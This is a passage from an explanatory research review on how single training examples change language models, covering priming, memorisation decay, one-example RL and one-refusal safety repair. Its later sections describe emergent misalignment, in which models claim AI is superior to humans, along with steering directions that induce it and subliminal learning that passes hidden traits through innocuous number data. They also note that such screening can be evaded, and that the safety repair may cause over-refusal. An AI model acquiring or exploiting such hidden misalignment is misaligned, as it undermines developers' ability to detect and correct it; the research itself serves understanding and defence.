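$$S_{\text{prime}} = \mathbb{E}_{X_T}\left[\frac{P_{\text{after}}(x_{key} \mid X_T)}{P_{\text{before}}(x_{key} \mid X_T)}\right]$$

If the probability of "vermilion" after the sand prompt rose from one in a million to one in a thousand, that prompt would contribute a ratio of 1,000. A word can have a high ratio and still be too rare to appear in practice, so Sun and colleagues also sampled continuations and found that the keywords appeared more often. Both scores compare the model with itself before training, so they include any effect of the other seven examples in each batch. A comparison with a twin would have removed that effect.

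After training on the hurricane text, the model used "vermilion" for the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin. One continuation described polluted water as "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion". The keyword sometimes replaced answers the model had previously given with high confidence. The effect was much weaker on prompts from other themes, such as countries or jobs.

Sun and colleagues tested eight quantities that can be measured before training, including the text's length, its readability and the model's overall loss on it. The best predictor of priming was the probability that the model gave the keyword in its original context. The text usually caused priming when this probability was below about $10^{-3}$, and caused very little when it was higher. The pattern held for Gemma, Llama, two sizes of PaLM 2 and an instruction-tuned model. It also appeared when the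 text came up only once every 20 batches, and three presentations were enough to produce it.

This forecast is made before training and requires only one pass of the model over the text. But it covers only the spread of a single word, which somebody has to choose in advance, and the landlord pair has no such word. The developer wants to know about refusals, which the model can phrase in many ways, and a threshold for colours and foods may not apply to them.

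The prediction gap alone does not explain the threshold. When the keyword's probability is $10^{-3}$, its gap is 0.999, and at $10^{-5}$ it is 0.99999, so the first training step pushes towards the keyword almost equally hard in both cases. The difference must come from the kernel or build up over the repeated steps.

Repetition also makes these experiments unlike ordinary fine-tuning. Each Outlandish text appeared in 20 batches of eight, while each pair in Fraser and colleagues' runs appeared five times in batches of 64, so an Outlandish text had 32 times as much total weight in the averaged gradients. Sun and colleagues also tested the model right after the insertions, before later training could undo any of the change. Their results are therefore weak evidence of what one exposure leaves in a finished model.

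### Two ways to limit the spread

If a low keyword probability causes priming, raising that probability should reduce priming. To test this, Sun and colleagues took the four texts that had caused the most priming for each keyword, 48 in all, and had Gemini rewrite them so that related words led up to the keyword. One text claimed that a ripe banana is vermilion. In the rewritten version, the banana is a bright red-orange colour, "more accurately described as vermilion". These "stepping stones" made the keyword much more probable. Median priming fell by 75 per cent in PaLM 2 and by about 50 per cent in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original claim. Ordinary paraphrases, and texts that spelled out the claim's consequences, reduced priming less.

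The comparison with paraphrases is evidence that keyword probability affects priming, but the paraphrases also add new words. The priming score counts only the original keyword, so it would miss a model that started to call sand "red-orange". Sun and colleagues suggest extending the measure to synonyms and related terms in future work.

Sun and colleagues found the other remedy by accident while testing how much of an update a model needs. Keeping only the largest 15 per cent of the weight changes preserved both memorisation and priming, as they expected from earlier work. Keeping only the next-largest 15 per cent reduced priming. They therefore reversed the usual pruning. After 20 steps, they reset the 8 per cent of weights that had changed most and kept all the other changes. Median priming fell by 96 per cent in PaLM 2, about 70 per cent in Gemma and about 50 per cent in Llama. Memorisation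 stayed largely intact, and PaLM 2 remained as good at predicting Wikipedia text. They could not explain why this works.

### One row of one batch

Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, measured the effect of a single exposure to a passage. They trained 32 GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters from scratch, one for each combination of eight seeds and four conditions. In three conditions, they replaced one row of a 256-row batch at step 200 of 9,536, when the learning rate first reached its peak. The new row had 1,024 tokens, including a 194-token passage. The passage was either a true account of Jimmie Nicol, who briefly replaced Ringo Starr as the Beatles' drummer, an invented story about a pianist called Gizmo Harrington, or random characters. In the fourth condition, the model kept the original row and served as a twin for comparison with the other three models trained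 from the same seed.

For each seed, all four models had bit-for-bit identical weights just before the change. Everything after that was deterministic, and the remaining data came in the same order, so any later difference between a model and its twin came from the replaced row. To separate the effect of the 194 tokens from that of the rest of the row, Speck and Shepard compared the Nicol and Harrington models on each passage.

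Fifty steps later, the model that had seen a passage predicted it better than the one that had not, by 0.039 nats per token for the Harrington passage and 0.044 for the Nicol passage. The difference had the same sign in all eight seeds. A nat is the unit of loss under natural logarithms, so 0.04 nats means that a typical token's probability was about 4 per cent higher, for example 0.104 instead of 0.100. By the end of training, the differences were +0.0095 and −0.0093, and neither was distinguishable from zero.

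The strength of this null result depends on the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect that an experiment would detect 80 per cent of the time given the variation between seeds. At the final step, this was 0.025 nats for the Harrington passage. The experiment would probably have detected the early effect of 0.039 nats if it had persisted, so there is good evidence that it shrank. For the Nicol passage, the minimum was 0.079 nats, almost twice the early effect, so that effect could have lasted unchanged without being detected.

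### Far apart in weights, close in loss

The weights kept moving apart even as the effect on the passage faded. The Euclidean distance between a Harrington model and its twin was 1.4 after fifty steps, 220 about halfway through training and 237 at the end. Averaged over all three passages, the final distance was 235, or 44 per cent of the 533 that separated twins with different seeds. Speck and Shepard consider 44 per cent a lower bound, because two seeds can produce nearly the same function with the internal units arranged differently, which inflates the 533. The random characters moved the weights about as far as the two stories did, so the distance is almost no guide to what the row contained.

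To check whether the models had also become functionally different, Speck and Shepard measured the loss barrier. They mixed the weights of two finished models in 21 proportions, from all of one to all of the other, and computed each mixture's loss on held-out text. The barrier is the greatest height of this curve above the straight line between the two models' own losses:

$$B = \max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1}\Big[\ell\big((1-\alpha)\theta + \alpha\theta'\big) - (1-\alpha)\,\ell(\theta) - \alpha\,\ell(\theta')\Big]$$

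A low barrier means the two sets of weights lie in the same basin, a connected region of low loss. The average barrier between a model and its twin was 0.148, which is 3 per cent of the 4.93 average between twins with different seeds. Replacing the row moved the model a long way, but it stayed in the same basin.

Before training the models, Speck and Shepard registered one main comparison, whether the Harrington passage produced a different barrier from the Nicol passage. The difference was 0.007, well below the minimum detectable effect of 0.032. Even a detectable difference would not have separated the effect of truth from that of familiarity, because they used only one pair of passages, and Nicol appeared four times in the training data while Harrington never appeared.

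Early in training, small changes often move the weights this far. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) changed a single weight at the start of training an image classifier, and the run diverged from an otherwise identical one. The same change had much less effect when made just 0.5 per cent of the way through training. Fine-tuning was generally more stable, though longer pretraining sometimes made language models less stable during it. In fine-tuned language models, they also found little or no correlation between weight distance and loss barrier. A developer who finds that the landlord pair moved the weights a long way therefore cannot conclude that it changed the assistant's behaviour.

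### How quickly a single exposure fades

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) tracked the decay in more detail with a larger experiment. They repeated a 50-billion-token stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They prepared 7,814 pairs of similar documents and randomly chose one document from each pair to insert into the training data. They compared the resulting model with the one OLMo's developers had released, which was trained with the same seed and the same data except for the inserted documents.

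On average, one exposure to a new document left an advantage of 0.022 nats per token at the end of the stage. Speck and Shepard could reliably detect an effect of 0.025, so their final models may have kept a slightly smaller trace that they missed. Banaei and colleagues could measure the effect because they averaged over 4,832 pairs. It varied so much between documents that they could identify only 3.8 per cent of the inserted ones when allowing one false alarm per hundred unseen documents.

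Banaei and colleagues tested checkpoints every 1,000 updates and found that the effect jumped when a document appeared and then declined. Documents inserted in the first 4,000 of about 24,000 updates had an average peak of 0.084 nats and kept at most 21 per cent of it. Those inserted after update 20,000 peaked at only 0.022 nats but kept up to 82 per cent. The learning rate fell steadily during the stage, so later documents had a weaker initial effect, but they also had less time to lose it. Both groups ended at roughly 0.018 nats, so someone who tested only the finished model might have concluded that it forgets nothing.

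More copies had a larger effect. For scientific papers, the effect grew almost in proportion to the number of exposures, from 0.023 nats for one to 0.73 for 32. The content also seems to matter. In an earlier study with repeated insertions, *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (Sun, Miller and colleagues, 2024), models still remembered facts that contradict common knowledge after tens of thousands of steps, but forgot mundane or scrambled texts much sooner.

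Banaei and colleagues inserted all their documents into the same run, so they did not isolate the effect of any single document. Papers they never inserted also became more predictable, by 0.042 nats, because the model had trained on so many similar papers. This shift was larger than the 0.023 nats a paper gained from its own inclusion, and they could separate the two effects only by using the matched pairs. Speck and Shepard had a similar problem with single rows. At the end of training, models with a replaced row differed from their twins by as much as 0.052 nats on a passage they had never trained on. Anyone comparing the twins directly would have mistaken this general drift for memory of the passage.

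None of these decay rates applies directly to fine-tuning. Speck and Shepard's models had learned very little before the exposure and trained for 9,335 more steps after it. In Fraser and colleagues' fine-tuning runs, every pair appeared once in the last pass through the data, on average about 114 steps before the end of training. A pair might therefore keep more of its effect than the Harrington passage did, although low learning rates near the end would make its initial effect smaller.

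The limited evidence from fine-tuning also suggests that timing matters. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) describes a small email-rewriting task in which researchers planted random codes in the training data. The model memorised the codes more strongly when they appeared later in training, with the same number of appearances and the same relative spacing. In *Hubble* (2025), a set of models built for research on memorisation, texts inserted only early in pretraining were likewise memorised less strongly than texts inserted late. If this also holds for behaviour, both the content of the landlord pair and its place in the final pass could matter to the developer.

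### Known causes, unknown mechanisms

A comparison with an exact twin shows that a row caused a difference, but not how.

Sun and colleagues tried to explain priming by suggesting that a surprising keyword needs a larger rise in probability to be learned, and that this rise might carry over to related prompts. If so, priming should increase along with memorisation. Over the first five training steps, the two increased together in PaLM 2 but not in Gemma or Llama, although keyword probability predicted priming in all three. Sun and colleagues write that they still do not know the mechanism.

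Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, propose a mechanism for a related problem. They taught a small transformer invented biographies and then fine-tuned it on new ones. Its recall of some old facts collapsed and later partly recovered, although those facts never reappeared in training. In a simplified model of this process, the activation $h_a$ for an old fact changes at a rate of

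$$\dot{h}_a \approx -\alpha\,\bar{\delta}$$

where $\alpha$ measures how much structure the prompts share and $\bar{\delta}$ is the average error vector of the new facts. If the new answers all come from one part of the vocabulary, their error vectors agree, and training shifts the activations for all the old facts in the same direction. The old answers are still stored, but the model cannot reach them until the shift reverses. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shift in the small transformer, the collapse disappeared. In a pretrained language model, removing a single direction from each weight update restored the old facts.

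The hurricane text could work in a similar way. It trains the model towards the same word 20 times, and its ending resembles many other sentences about colour, so the updates might shift all of those sentences towards "vermilion". This would fit both the weaker priming on other themes and the kernel account of how a step spreads. But Palit and colleagues studied sets of facts and did not test priming. Their account also doesn't explain why PaLM 2 behaved differently from the other two models.

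It is also unclear how far these results extend to large models. The Llama model in Sun and colleagues' experiments had 7 billion parameters, and the models with exact twins were much smaller. Each of Speck and Shepard's 32 runs took almost ten hours, about 315 hours in total, and together they tested only three passages at one point in training. Speck and Shepard found that matching models by seed barely reduced the noise in their main comparison. With the same computing time, they would now use more pairs of passages instead of more seeds, since extra seeds cannot show whether a result holds for other texts.

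## Experiments that train on one example alone

When an example is the only training data, no later examples weaken its effect. Training on one maths problem roughly doubled a small model's scores on mathematics benchmarks, and training on one refusal restored the safety behaviour of models that fine-tuning had damaged. It is less clear whether these examples taught the models anything new or only brought out what they had learned in earlier training.

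### One maths problem

Unlike supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs only a question and its final answer. The model writes its own solutions, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the correct solutions more probable.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, used reinforcement learning to train a model on a single problem. Their main model was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small open model already specialised in mathematics. They first trained it on 1,209 problems and ranked these by how much the model's accuracy on each one varied during the run. The top-ranked problem is to find the wind speed that exerts a given pressure on a sail. Its reference answer, 12.8, is slightly wrong, as the true value is about 12.7.

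The researchers then started again from the original model, filled every batch with 128 copies of the sail problem, and had the model write eight solutions to each copy. Training ran for up to 2,000 steps. They did the same with a geometry problem, and with both problems together.

| Training problems | MATH500 (%) | Average of six benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 | 17.6 |
| Sail problem | 72.8 | 35.0 |
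| Geometry problem | 73.6 | 35.7 |
| Both | 74.8 | 36.6 |
| All 1,209 | 73.6 | 35.9 |

MATH500, one of the six benchmarks, has 500 competition problems. Each run's scores come from the saved checkpoint with the best average on these same six benchmarks. Choosing checkpoints this way slightly inflates the scores of all the trained models, but it cannot explain a doubling.

The model was solving the sail problem almost every time before step 100, but its average test score rose by a further 3.4 points up to step 1,540. When it trained on the geometry problem, the average rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. After about 1,400 steps, or 1.4 million attempts, the model began to overfit the sail problem, and its solutions to that problem eventually turned into multilingual gibberish with the correct calculation mixed in. At step 1,860 it still scored 74 per cent on MATH500, and its solutions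 to test problems read normally.

Wang and colleagues trained a model on each of 14 problems separately, and 12 of them raised the MATH500 score by 28 to 38 points. The model almost never earned a reward on the other two. One had a wrong reference answer and raised the score by 18 points, and the other was too hard and raised it by 9. A problem's subject did not predict where training on it would help. The number theory score was 66 per cent after training on one number theory problem and 82 per cent after training on a precalculus problem.

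If so many problems can do the same job, the sail problem's counterfactual effect within the full set is probably close to zero.

### Why one prompt keeps providing signal

The eight solutions to each copy form a group. The training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), gives each correct solution a reward $r_i$ of 1 and each incorrect one a reward of 0. It then compares every solution with the rest of its group:

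$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_8)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_8)}$$

The result, $A_i$, is the solution's advantage. Apart from safeguards against large updates, the algorithm takes an ordinary supervised step on each solution, scaled by its advantage and reversed if the advantage is negative. A group has no effect if its eight solutions are all right or all wrong.

Before training, the model answered 12.8 to the sail problem 6.3 per cent of the time. At that rate, about 41 per cent of groups, or 52 of the 128 in a batch, contain both rewarded and unrewarded solutions. In a group with a single success, the correct solution has an advantage of 2.65 and each of the others has −0.38. Once the model is right 99 per cent of the time, about ten groups per batch still contain a failure, so the signal becomes rarer but does not stop. A lone failure in a group has an advantage of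 −2.65. Wang and colleagues included a term that encourages varied output, which keeps producing such failures. Without it, test scores improved little after step 150.

Fifty supervised steps on the landlord pair would all push the assistant towards the same two sentences, whereas fifty steps on the sail problem use 51,200 sampled solutions with different wording and mistakes. The updates from the sail problem therefore reach far more contexts than one would expect from the problem's text.

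Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models II*, tested directly whether this variety matters. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes solutions and a stronger teacher model supplies its next-token probabilities at every position. The researchers trained a student on 1, 4, 16 or 64 different solutions to one problem, repeating them to fill batches of the same size. Test accuracy rose with each increase. When the student kept writing new solutions to a single problem, its accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks rose from 59.1 to 66.9 per cent in 300 steps, compared with 70.8 per cent when it trained on about 17,000 problems.

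Distillation gained more than twice as much as reinforcement learning on the same problem over 1,000 steps, because the reinforcement learning groups soon became nearly uniform while the teacher and student still differed on individual tokens.

Repetition can determine whether reinforcement learning works. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026), small models played puzzle games in which they sometimes had to give up on a familiar tool and try another. When the models trained on 400 puzzles once each, one of ten runs learned to switch tools. When they trained on the same puzzles eight times each, all ten did. The best predictor of whether a run learned to switch was the expected number of groups of attempts that contained a successful switch. With about 35 such groups, a run had even odds of learning it. Each repetition of a puzzle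 adds a new group because the model makes new attempts at it.

### Where one problem is not enough

Wu, Wang and colleagues argue in *Mirage or Method?* (2025) that one-example training works only if the model is already strong at the task. They measure strength by pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 300 steps, using one maths problem for the maths tests and one logic puzzle for the logic tests. SynLogic is a collection of synthetic logic puzzles, and Operation is one category of a benchmark designed to require little prior knowledge.

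| Model and test | Before (%) | One example (%) | Full set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH500 | 40.8 | 65.2 | 71.0 |
| Qwen, Operation | 27.2 | 69.2 | 82.4 |
| Qwen, SynLogic | 1.5 | 0.8 | 42.6 |
| Llama, MATH500 | 32.5 | 30.3 | 38.6 |
| Llama, Operation | 60.4 | 69.2 | 76.0 |
| Llama, SynLogic | 0.8 | 0.8 | 21.0 |

Both models could learn SynLogic from the full set, but neither learned it from one puzzle. However, the models never solved the chosen puzzle at the start, so its groups of attempts provided no training signal, and the failure may reflect the puzzle more than the models. Wu and colleagues therefore added two puzzles that each model solved between one and five times in 16 attempts. Both models mastered these within a few dozen steps and improved on other puzzles of the same type, but not on other types. This result is better evidence for their claim, and it also shows that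 one example can produce narrow learning on an unfamiliar task.

Qwen gained 42 points on Operation after they trained it on a puzzle it could not solve. It still gained 34 when they trained it on the full logic set with deliberately incorrect rewards. Most of the improvement evidently did not depend on learning to solve the training puzzle.

The models may have seen some test questions before, which would inflate their mathematics results, but training on one example can improve a model even without such leaks. Given the first 60 per cent of a MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-7B completed the rest word for word 21 per cent of the time, and Llama did so 4 per cent of the time. Neither model could complete any Operation question this way, yet both improved on Operation after training on one example.

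Theory also gives reason to expect the outcome to depend on the starting model. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves that, in a simple case, reinforcement learning gets stuck if the model picks the correct subtask too rarely at the start.

### One refusal that restores safety

Even small amounts of harmful fine-tuning data can undo a model's safety training. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, found that a single supervised example can repair the damage. They collected 256 harmful requests, paired each with a refusal, and used an optimisation procedure to select one pair, aiming for a repaired model that behaves like the original on harmful requests and like the fine-tuned model on its new task. In the selected pair, the user asks how to bypass system security checks and the assistant declines in two short sentences. They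 trained the fine-tuned model on this pair for ten passes.

The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model fulfilled. The models in the first three rows were fine-tuned on harmless database queries, and those in the last three were fine-tuned on harmful examples.

| Fine-tuning data and model | Original (%) | After fine-tuning (%) | After one refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries, Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 18.5 | 0.0 |
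| Queries, Mistral-7B | 23.6 | 34.5 | 17.0 |
| Queries, Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1 | 27.0 | 9.7 |
| Harmful, Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 95.5 | 0.0 |
| Harmful, Mistral-7B | 23.6 | 98.5 | 16.4 |
| Harmful, Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1 | 98.8 | 10.0 |

Scores on the database task fell by at most 0.2 points. GPT-4.1 also recovered fully, but OpenAI's fine-tuning service requires at least ten examples, so that run used ten.

Every model in the table fulfilled fewer harmful requests than it did originally, so training on the refusal did more than reverse the damage. It may also have made the models too cautious. The tests of usefulness covered tasks such as database queries, arithmetic and general knowledge. Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones would be a harder test.

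The choice of refusal mattered more than the choice of maths problem. A damaged Llama-2-7B-Chat fulfilled 95.2 per cent of harmful requests. Training it on any one of three refusals of broadly worded requests reduced that rate to 0.3 per cent or less, while training it on a refusal to write malware reduced it only to 16.4 per cent.

### Does one gradient stand in for a batch?

Zhang and colleagues explain the repair through the shape of the gradient. They split each weight matrix's gradient into rank-one pieces, ordered by their strengths $\sigma_i$, and calculated how much of its total energy the strongest $k$ pieces contain:

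$$\mathrm{CER}(k) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \sigma_i^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

They then compared the directions $U$ in one refusal's gradient with the directions $\bar U$ in the average gradient of the whole safety set. Their overlap score is 0 if the two sets of directions are perpendicular and 1 if one contains the other:

$$\phi = \frac{\lVert U^\top \bar U \rVert_F^2}{\min(\mathrm{rank}\,U,\ \mathrm{rank}\,\bar U)}$$

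| Measure | Llama-2 | Llama-3.1 | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy in the top 10 pieces | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Energy in the top 20 pieces | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Energy in the top 100 pieces | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Overlap with the batch, security refusal | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Overlap with the batch, refusal to help cause damage | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

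On this account, different refusals push the weights in nearly the same few directions, so training on one refusal can replace training on a batch. One experiment supports part of this account. The researchers changed a damaged model's weights along only the 20 strongest components of the refusal's gradient, and the model's safety returned to its earlier level. Changing the weights too much made the model refuse harmless requests.

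The two measurements are weaker evidence. A gradient's rank cannot exceed the number of tokens in the example, so any short example would have a concentrated gradient, whatever its subject. A batch of 256 refusals contains thousands of tokens, and its gradient can cover so many directions that almost any example would overlap with it unless one keeps only the strongest directions. The overlap score is also the same whether two gradients point in the same direction or in opposite ones. A short, harmless example on another subject would provide a baseline. If its gradient overlapped with the batch's nearly as much, the measurements would be little evidence about safety.

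Zhang and colleagues also prove, under assumptions about the curvature of the loss, that the number of training steps a model needs to learn the one refusal does not depend on the model's size. The proof doesn't explain why the model then refuses other requests.

### Teaching or eliciting

For mathematics, most of the evidence suggests that training on a single problem brought out abilities the model already had. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues rewarded any readable final answer to the sail problem, right or wrong. The average score rose from 17.6 to 29.2 per cent, a gain two-thirds as large as that from rewarding only correct answers. Much of the original model's trouble was in presenting its answers, since it often repeated itself at the end of a response and never gave a usable answer.

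The researchers also put the sail problem and a model-written solution into the prompt of the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B, without training it. Its average score rose from 22.4 to 37.4 per cent, while training on the problem instead raised it to only 40.2. An ability that a prompt can bring out must already be in the weights. These controls leave a few points of each model's gain unexplained, which could reflect either new skill or more reliable use of existing skill.

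Pass@k can help to show whether training adds new abilities or only makes existing solutions more likely. A model that solves a problem once in 50 attempts has a 2 per cent chance of solving it in one attempt, but a 73 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 64. Making existing solutions more likely should therefore raise pass@1 and leave pass@64 about the same, while adding new abilities should raise both. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes such a test for ordinary reinforcement learning on a 14-billion-parameter model. Pass@1 rose by 2.1 points and pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633, but the test had only 30 problems, so that fall amounts to one problem.

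Even a clear result would be somewhat ambiguous, because a very rare behaviour can look absent. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues controlled how often their models saw the correct switch in pretraining. When it made up 1 in 232 decisions or fewer, none of 90 runs learned it. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned it at the 1-in-232 rate. The final models used a strategy the original models almost never used, so "eliciting" describes where the behaviour came from but understates how much the models changed.

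In distillation, the example may contribute almost nothing. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (*What Matters in On-Policy Distillation?*, 2026) trained a student model on each of 24 problems separately, and each one improved the student, including some that neither student nor teacher could solve. Fu and colleagues got nearly the same improvement from an empty prompt as from real maths questions. The student learns from the teacher, and the prompt mainly gets the student to start writing.

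*On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) attributes most of the reasoning gains from reinforcement learning to rank-one components of the weights. A change this small could either add a behaviour or make an existing one easier to trigger, so its size does not show which happened.

The comparisons needed to explain the safety repair are still missing. Zhang and colleagues repaired only models that had undergone safety training before the damage, so training on the refusal may have reactivated what remained of that earlier training. If the same refusal produced equally broad and selective refusals in a model that had never had safety training, earlier safety training could not be the explanation. The landlord pair, a short refusal of a harmless request, would be another useful control. If it repaired a damaged model just as well, the repair would depend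 on a general tendency to refuse and not on anything the model had learned about harm.

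## What fine-tuning leaves inside the model

A model that has recovered old safety training and one that has newly learned to refuse could give the same answers. To tell such cases apart, researchers compare a model's activations before and after fine-tuning, a method called model diffing. Nearly all of this work is on fine-tuning with whole datasets, so conclusions about single examples are mostly inferred from it.

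### A trace on unrelated text

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) examines 33 models, each fine-tuned for one narrow purpose. Twenty had learned false facts, such as wrong rules for baking cakes, from synthetic documents. Six had been trained on harmful advice, six played a game of hinting at a secret word, and one had learned to prefer cats. The paper's method, the Activation Difference Lens, requires the original and fine-tuned models but not the fine-tuning data.

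They begin by running both models on 10,000 passages of ordinary pretraining text. At each of the first five token positions $j$, they subtract the original model's middle-layer activation from the fine-tuned model's and average over the passages:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[h^{\text{ft}}_j(x_n) - h^{\text{base}}_j(x_n)\right]$$

The passages are unrelated to the fine-tuning, so a consistent difference means the model's activations have shifted even where the training topic is absent.

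The researchers then decode $\bar\delta_j$ into words using a technique called Patchscope, which worked better than the logit lens. They insert a scaled copy of $\bar\delta_j$ at the end of a prompt that repeats one token after another, and record which tokens the model predicts next. The cat model was trained only on number sequences, yet its top tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

Finally, they steer the fine-tuned model by adding a multiple of the difference $\bar\delta_j$ to its activations while it answers everyday requests, using the largest multiple that keeps the text coherent. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model trained on risky financial advice recommended high-growth stocks.

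Minder and colleagues measured how informative these results are by giving them to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what the fine-tuning was for. Baseline agents received ordinary answers to the same requests. Both kinds of agent could also send a limited number of prompts to the two models.

| Agent | Prompts allowed | Identified the broad aim (%) | Identified specific details (%) |
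|---|---|---|---|
| With the lens | 0 | 82 | 24 |
| With the lens | 5 | 91 | 30 |
| Without the lens | 50 | 39 | 1 |

Minder and colleagues suspect the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training text is about baking, a model can lower its loss by making text about baking more likely in every context. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activation along $\bar\delta_j$ with the original model's. The loss on the fine-tuning data rose in all three models they tested, and the loss on ordinary text fell in two of them.

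Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the trace. With 40,000 fine-tuning documents, adding 4,000 ordinary passages weakened the trace substantially, and adding 40,000 left the agents unable to reliably identify even the broad aim of the fine-tuning. The mixing also made the models learn the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B. Chat training that covers many subjects left little or no trace in the first place.

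This pattern suggests that the lens detects what the examples have in common. The shared effects of thousands of baking texts on the activations add up, while the effects peculiar to each text mostly average out. The lens would therefore probably detect no trace of the landlord pair in a varied set of 10,000 pairs. Fifty steps on that pair alone might leave a clear trace, since every step would push the activations in the same direction. This is a guess, because Minder and colleagues also found that smaller fine-tuning sets left weaker traces.

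### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that narrow bad data can produce, in models they had trained to write insecure code. The models also misbehaved in conversations unrelated to programming, for example by asserting that AI is superior to humans. Training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless recommendations about extreme sports has the same effect.

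Researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on bad medical advice to find out what such data changes inside the model. They averaged its activations over misaligned answers and over aligned ones, and took the difference as a "misalignment direction". When they added this direction to the original chat model's activations, up to half of its answers were misaligned.

They also built a much simpler misaligned model, using nine LoRA adapters of rank one in nine different layers. A rank-one adapter changes a weight matrix by $\Delta W = b\,a^\top$, so for an input activation $h$ it adds

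$$\Delta W h = (a^\top h)\, b$$

The vector $a$ determines how strongly the adapter responds to the input, and $b$ is the vector it adds. Because these adapters were applied to the last matrix of the MLP, each $b$ was added directly to the residual stream, like a steering vector whose strength varies from token to token.

The nine-adapter model gave misaligned answers 11.25 per cent of the time. Removing one direction from its residual stream reduced this to 1 per cent. Removing the same direction from a model trained on extreme sports with 336 adapters of rank 32 reduced misalignment from 20.2 to 4.5 per cent.

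Each rank-one adapter produces a single number, $a^\top h$, for every token. To study what the adapters respond to, the researchers trained simple classifiers on these numbers to separate aligned from misaligned answers, with and without medical content. Six adapters carried information about misalignment in general, and two were specific to bad medical advice. Steering with each group separately supported this division. However, the best classifier was right 69 per cent of the time, so the specialisation is only a tendency.

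A model with one rank-one adapter also became broadly misaligned, but the adapter's vector $b$ was almost perpendicular to the misalignment direction at the same layer, with a cosine similarity of only 0.04. Removing the misalignment direction from $b$ reduced misalignment by 30 per cent, whereas removing it from the residual stream at that layer reduced misalignment by 76 per cent. The effects of $b$ and the misalignment direction on later activations were more alike, with a cosine similarity of 0.42, so later layers seem to turn different changes into similar behaviour. A developer who screens examples by projecting them onto a known misalignment direction could therefore miss some that cause misalignment through other directions.

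Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for the components that produce the behaviour. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on each of the three kinds of bad advice, and ranked 368 attention heads by how far each one moved the original model's activations towards misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three models. The researchers then replaced the output of each model's top five heads with the original model's output:

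| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers (%) | After replacing the top five heads (%) | After replacing five random heads (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Financial | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| Sports | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

The heads clearly matter, but the remaining misalignment must come from elsewhere. The test used only nine prompts. The overlap between models may also be partly an artefact, because Haseeb and Tahir estimated all three misalignment directions from the same 50 pairs of answers, which the medical model wrote.

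Some of the relevant directions exist before fine-tuning. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its share of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent. An honesty vector taken from the model before this training still lowered that share. But misalignment may be harder to undo than to cause. In the small synthetic tasks of *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), one direction could induce misalignment but only partly reverse it.

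If medical and sports examples push a model in overlapping directions, many examples within either set can probably replace one another, as the maths problems did. Only retraining can establish which examples cause the effect.

### Subliminal learning

Readers can spot bad medical advice in training data, but in subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues discovered, the examples don't mention the trait the model picks up. In one experiment, a teacher model prompted to love cats continues sequences of random numbers. The researchers discard any output containing anything but numbers and fine-tune a student model on the rest. If the student started as a copy of the same model as the teacher, it often becomes more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

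Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a single small training step. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, restate its core. Suppose teacher and student start from the same weights, and the teacher has since moved by a small amount $\Delta\theta$. On any input, their outputs then differ by about $J\Delta\theta$, where $J$ holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. A gradient step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by

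$$\delta\theta \propto J^\top J\,\Delta\theta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta\theta^\top\delta\theta \propto \lVert J\Delta\theta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student's step can never point away from the teacher's. If the teacher took a small gradient step to increase its preference for cats, then to first order the student's step either increases the student's preference for cats or leaves it unchanged. This holds for any input, including random numbers. Unlike most findings about what fine-tuning leaves behind, this one applies directly to a single example.

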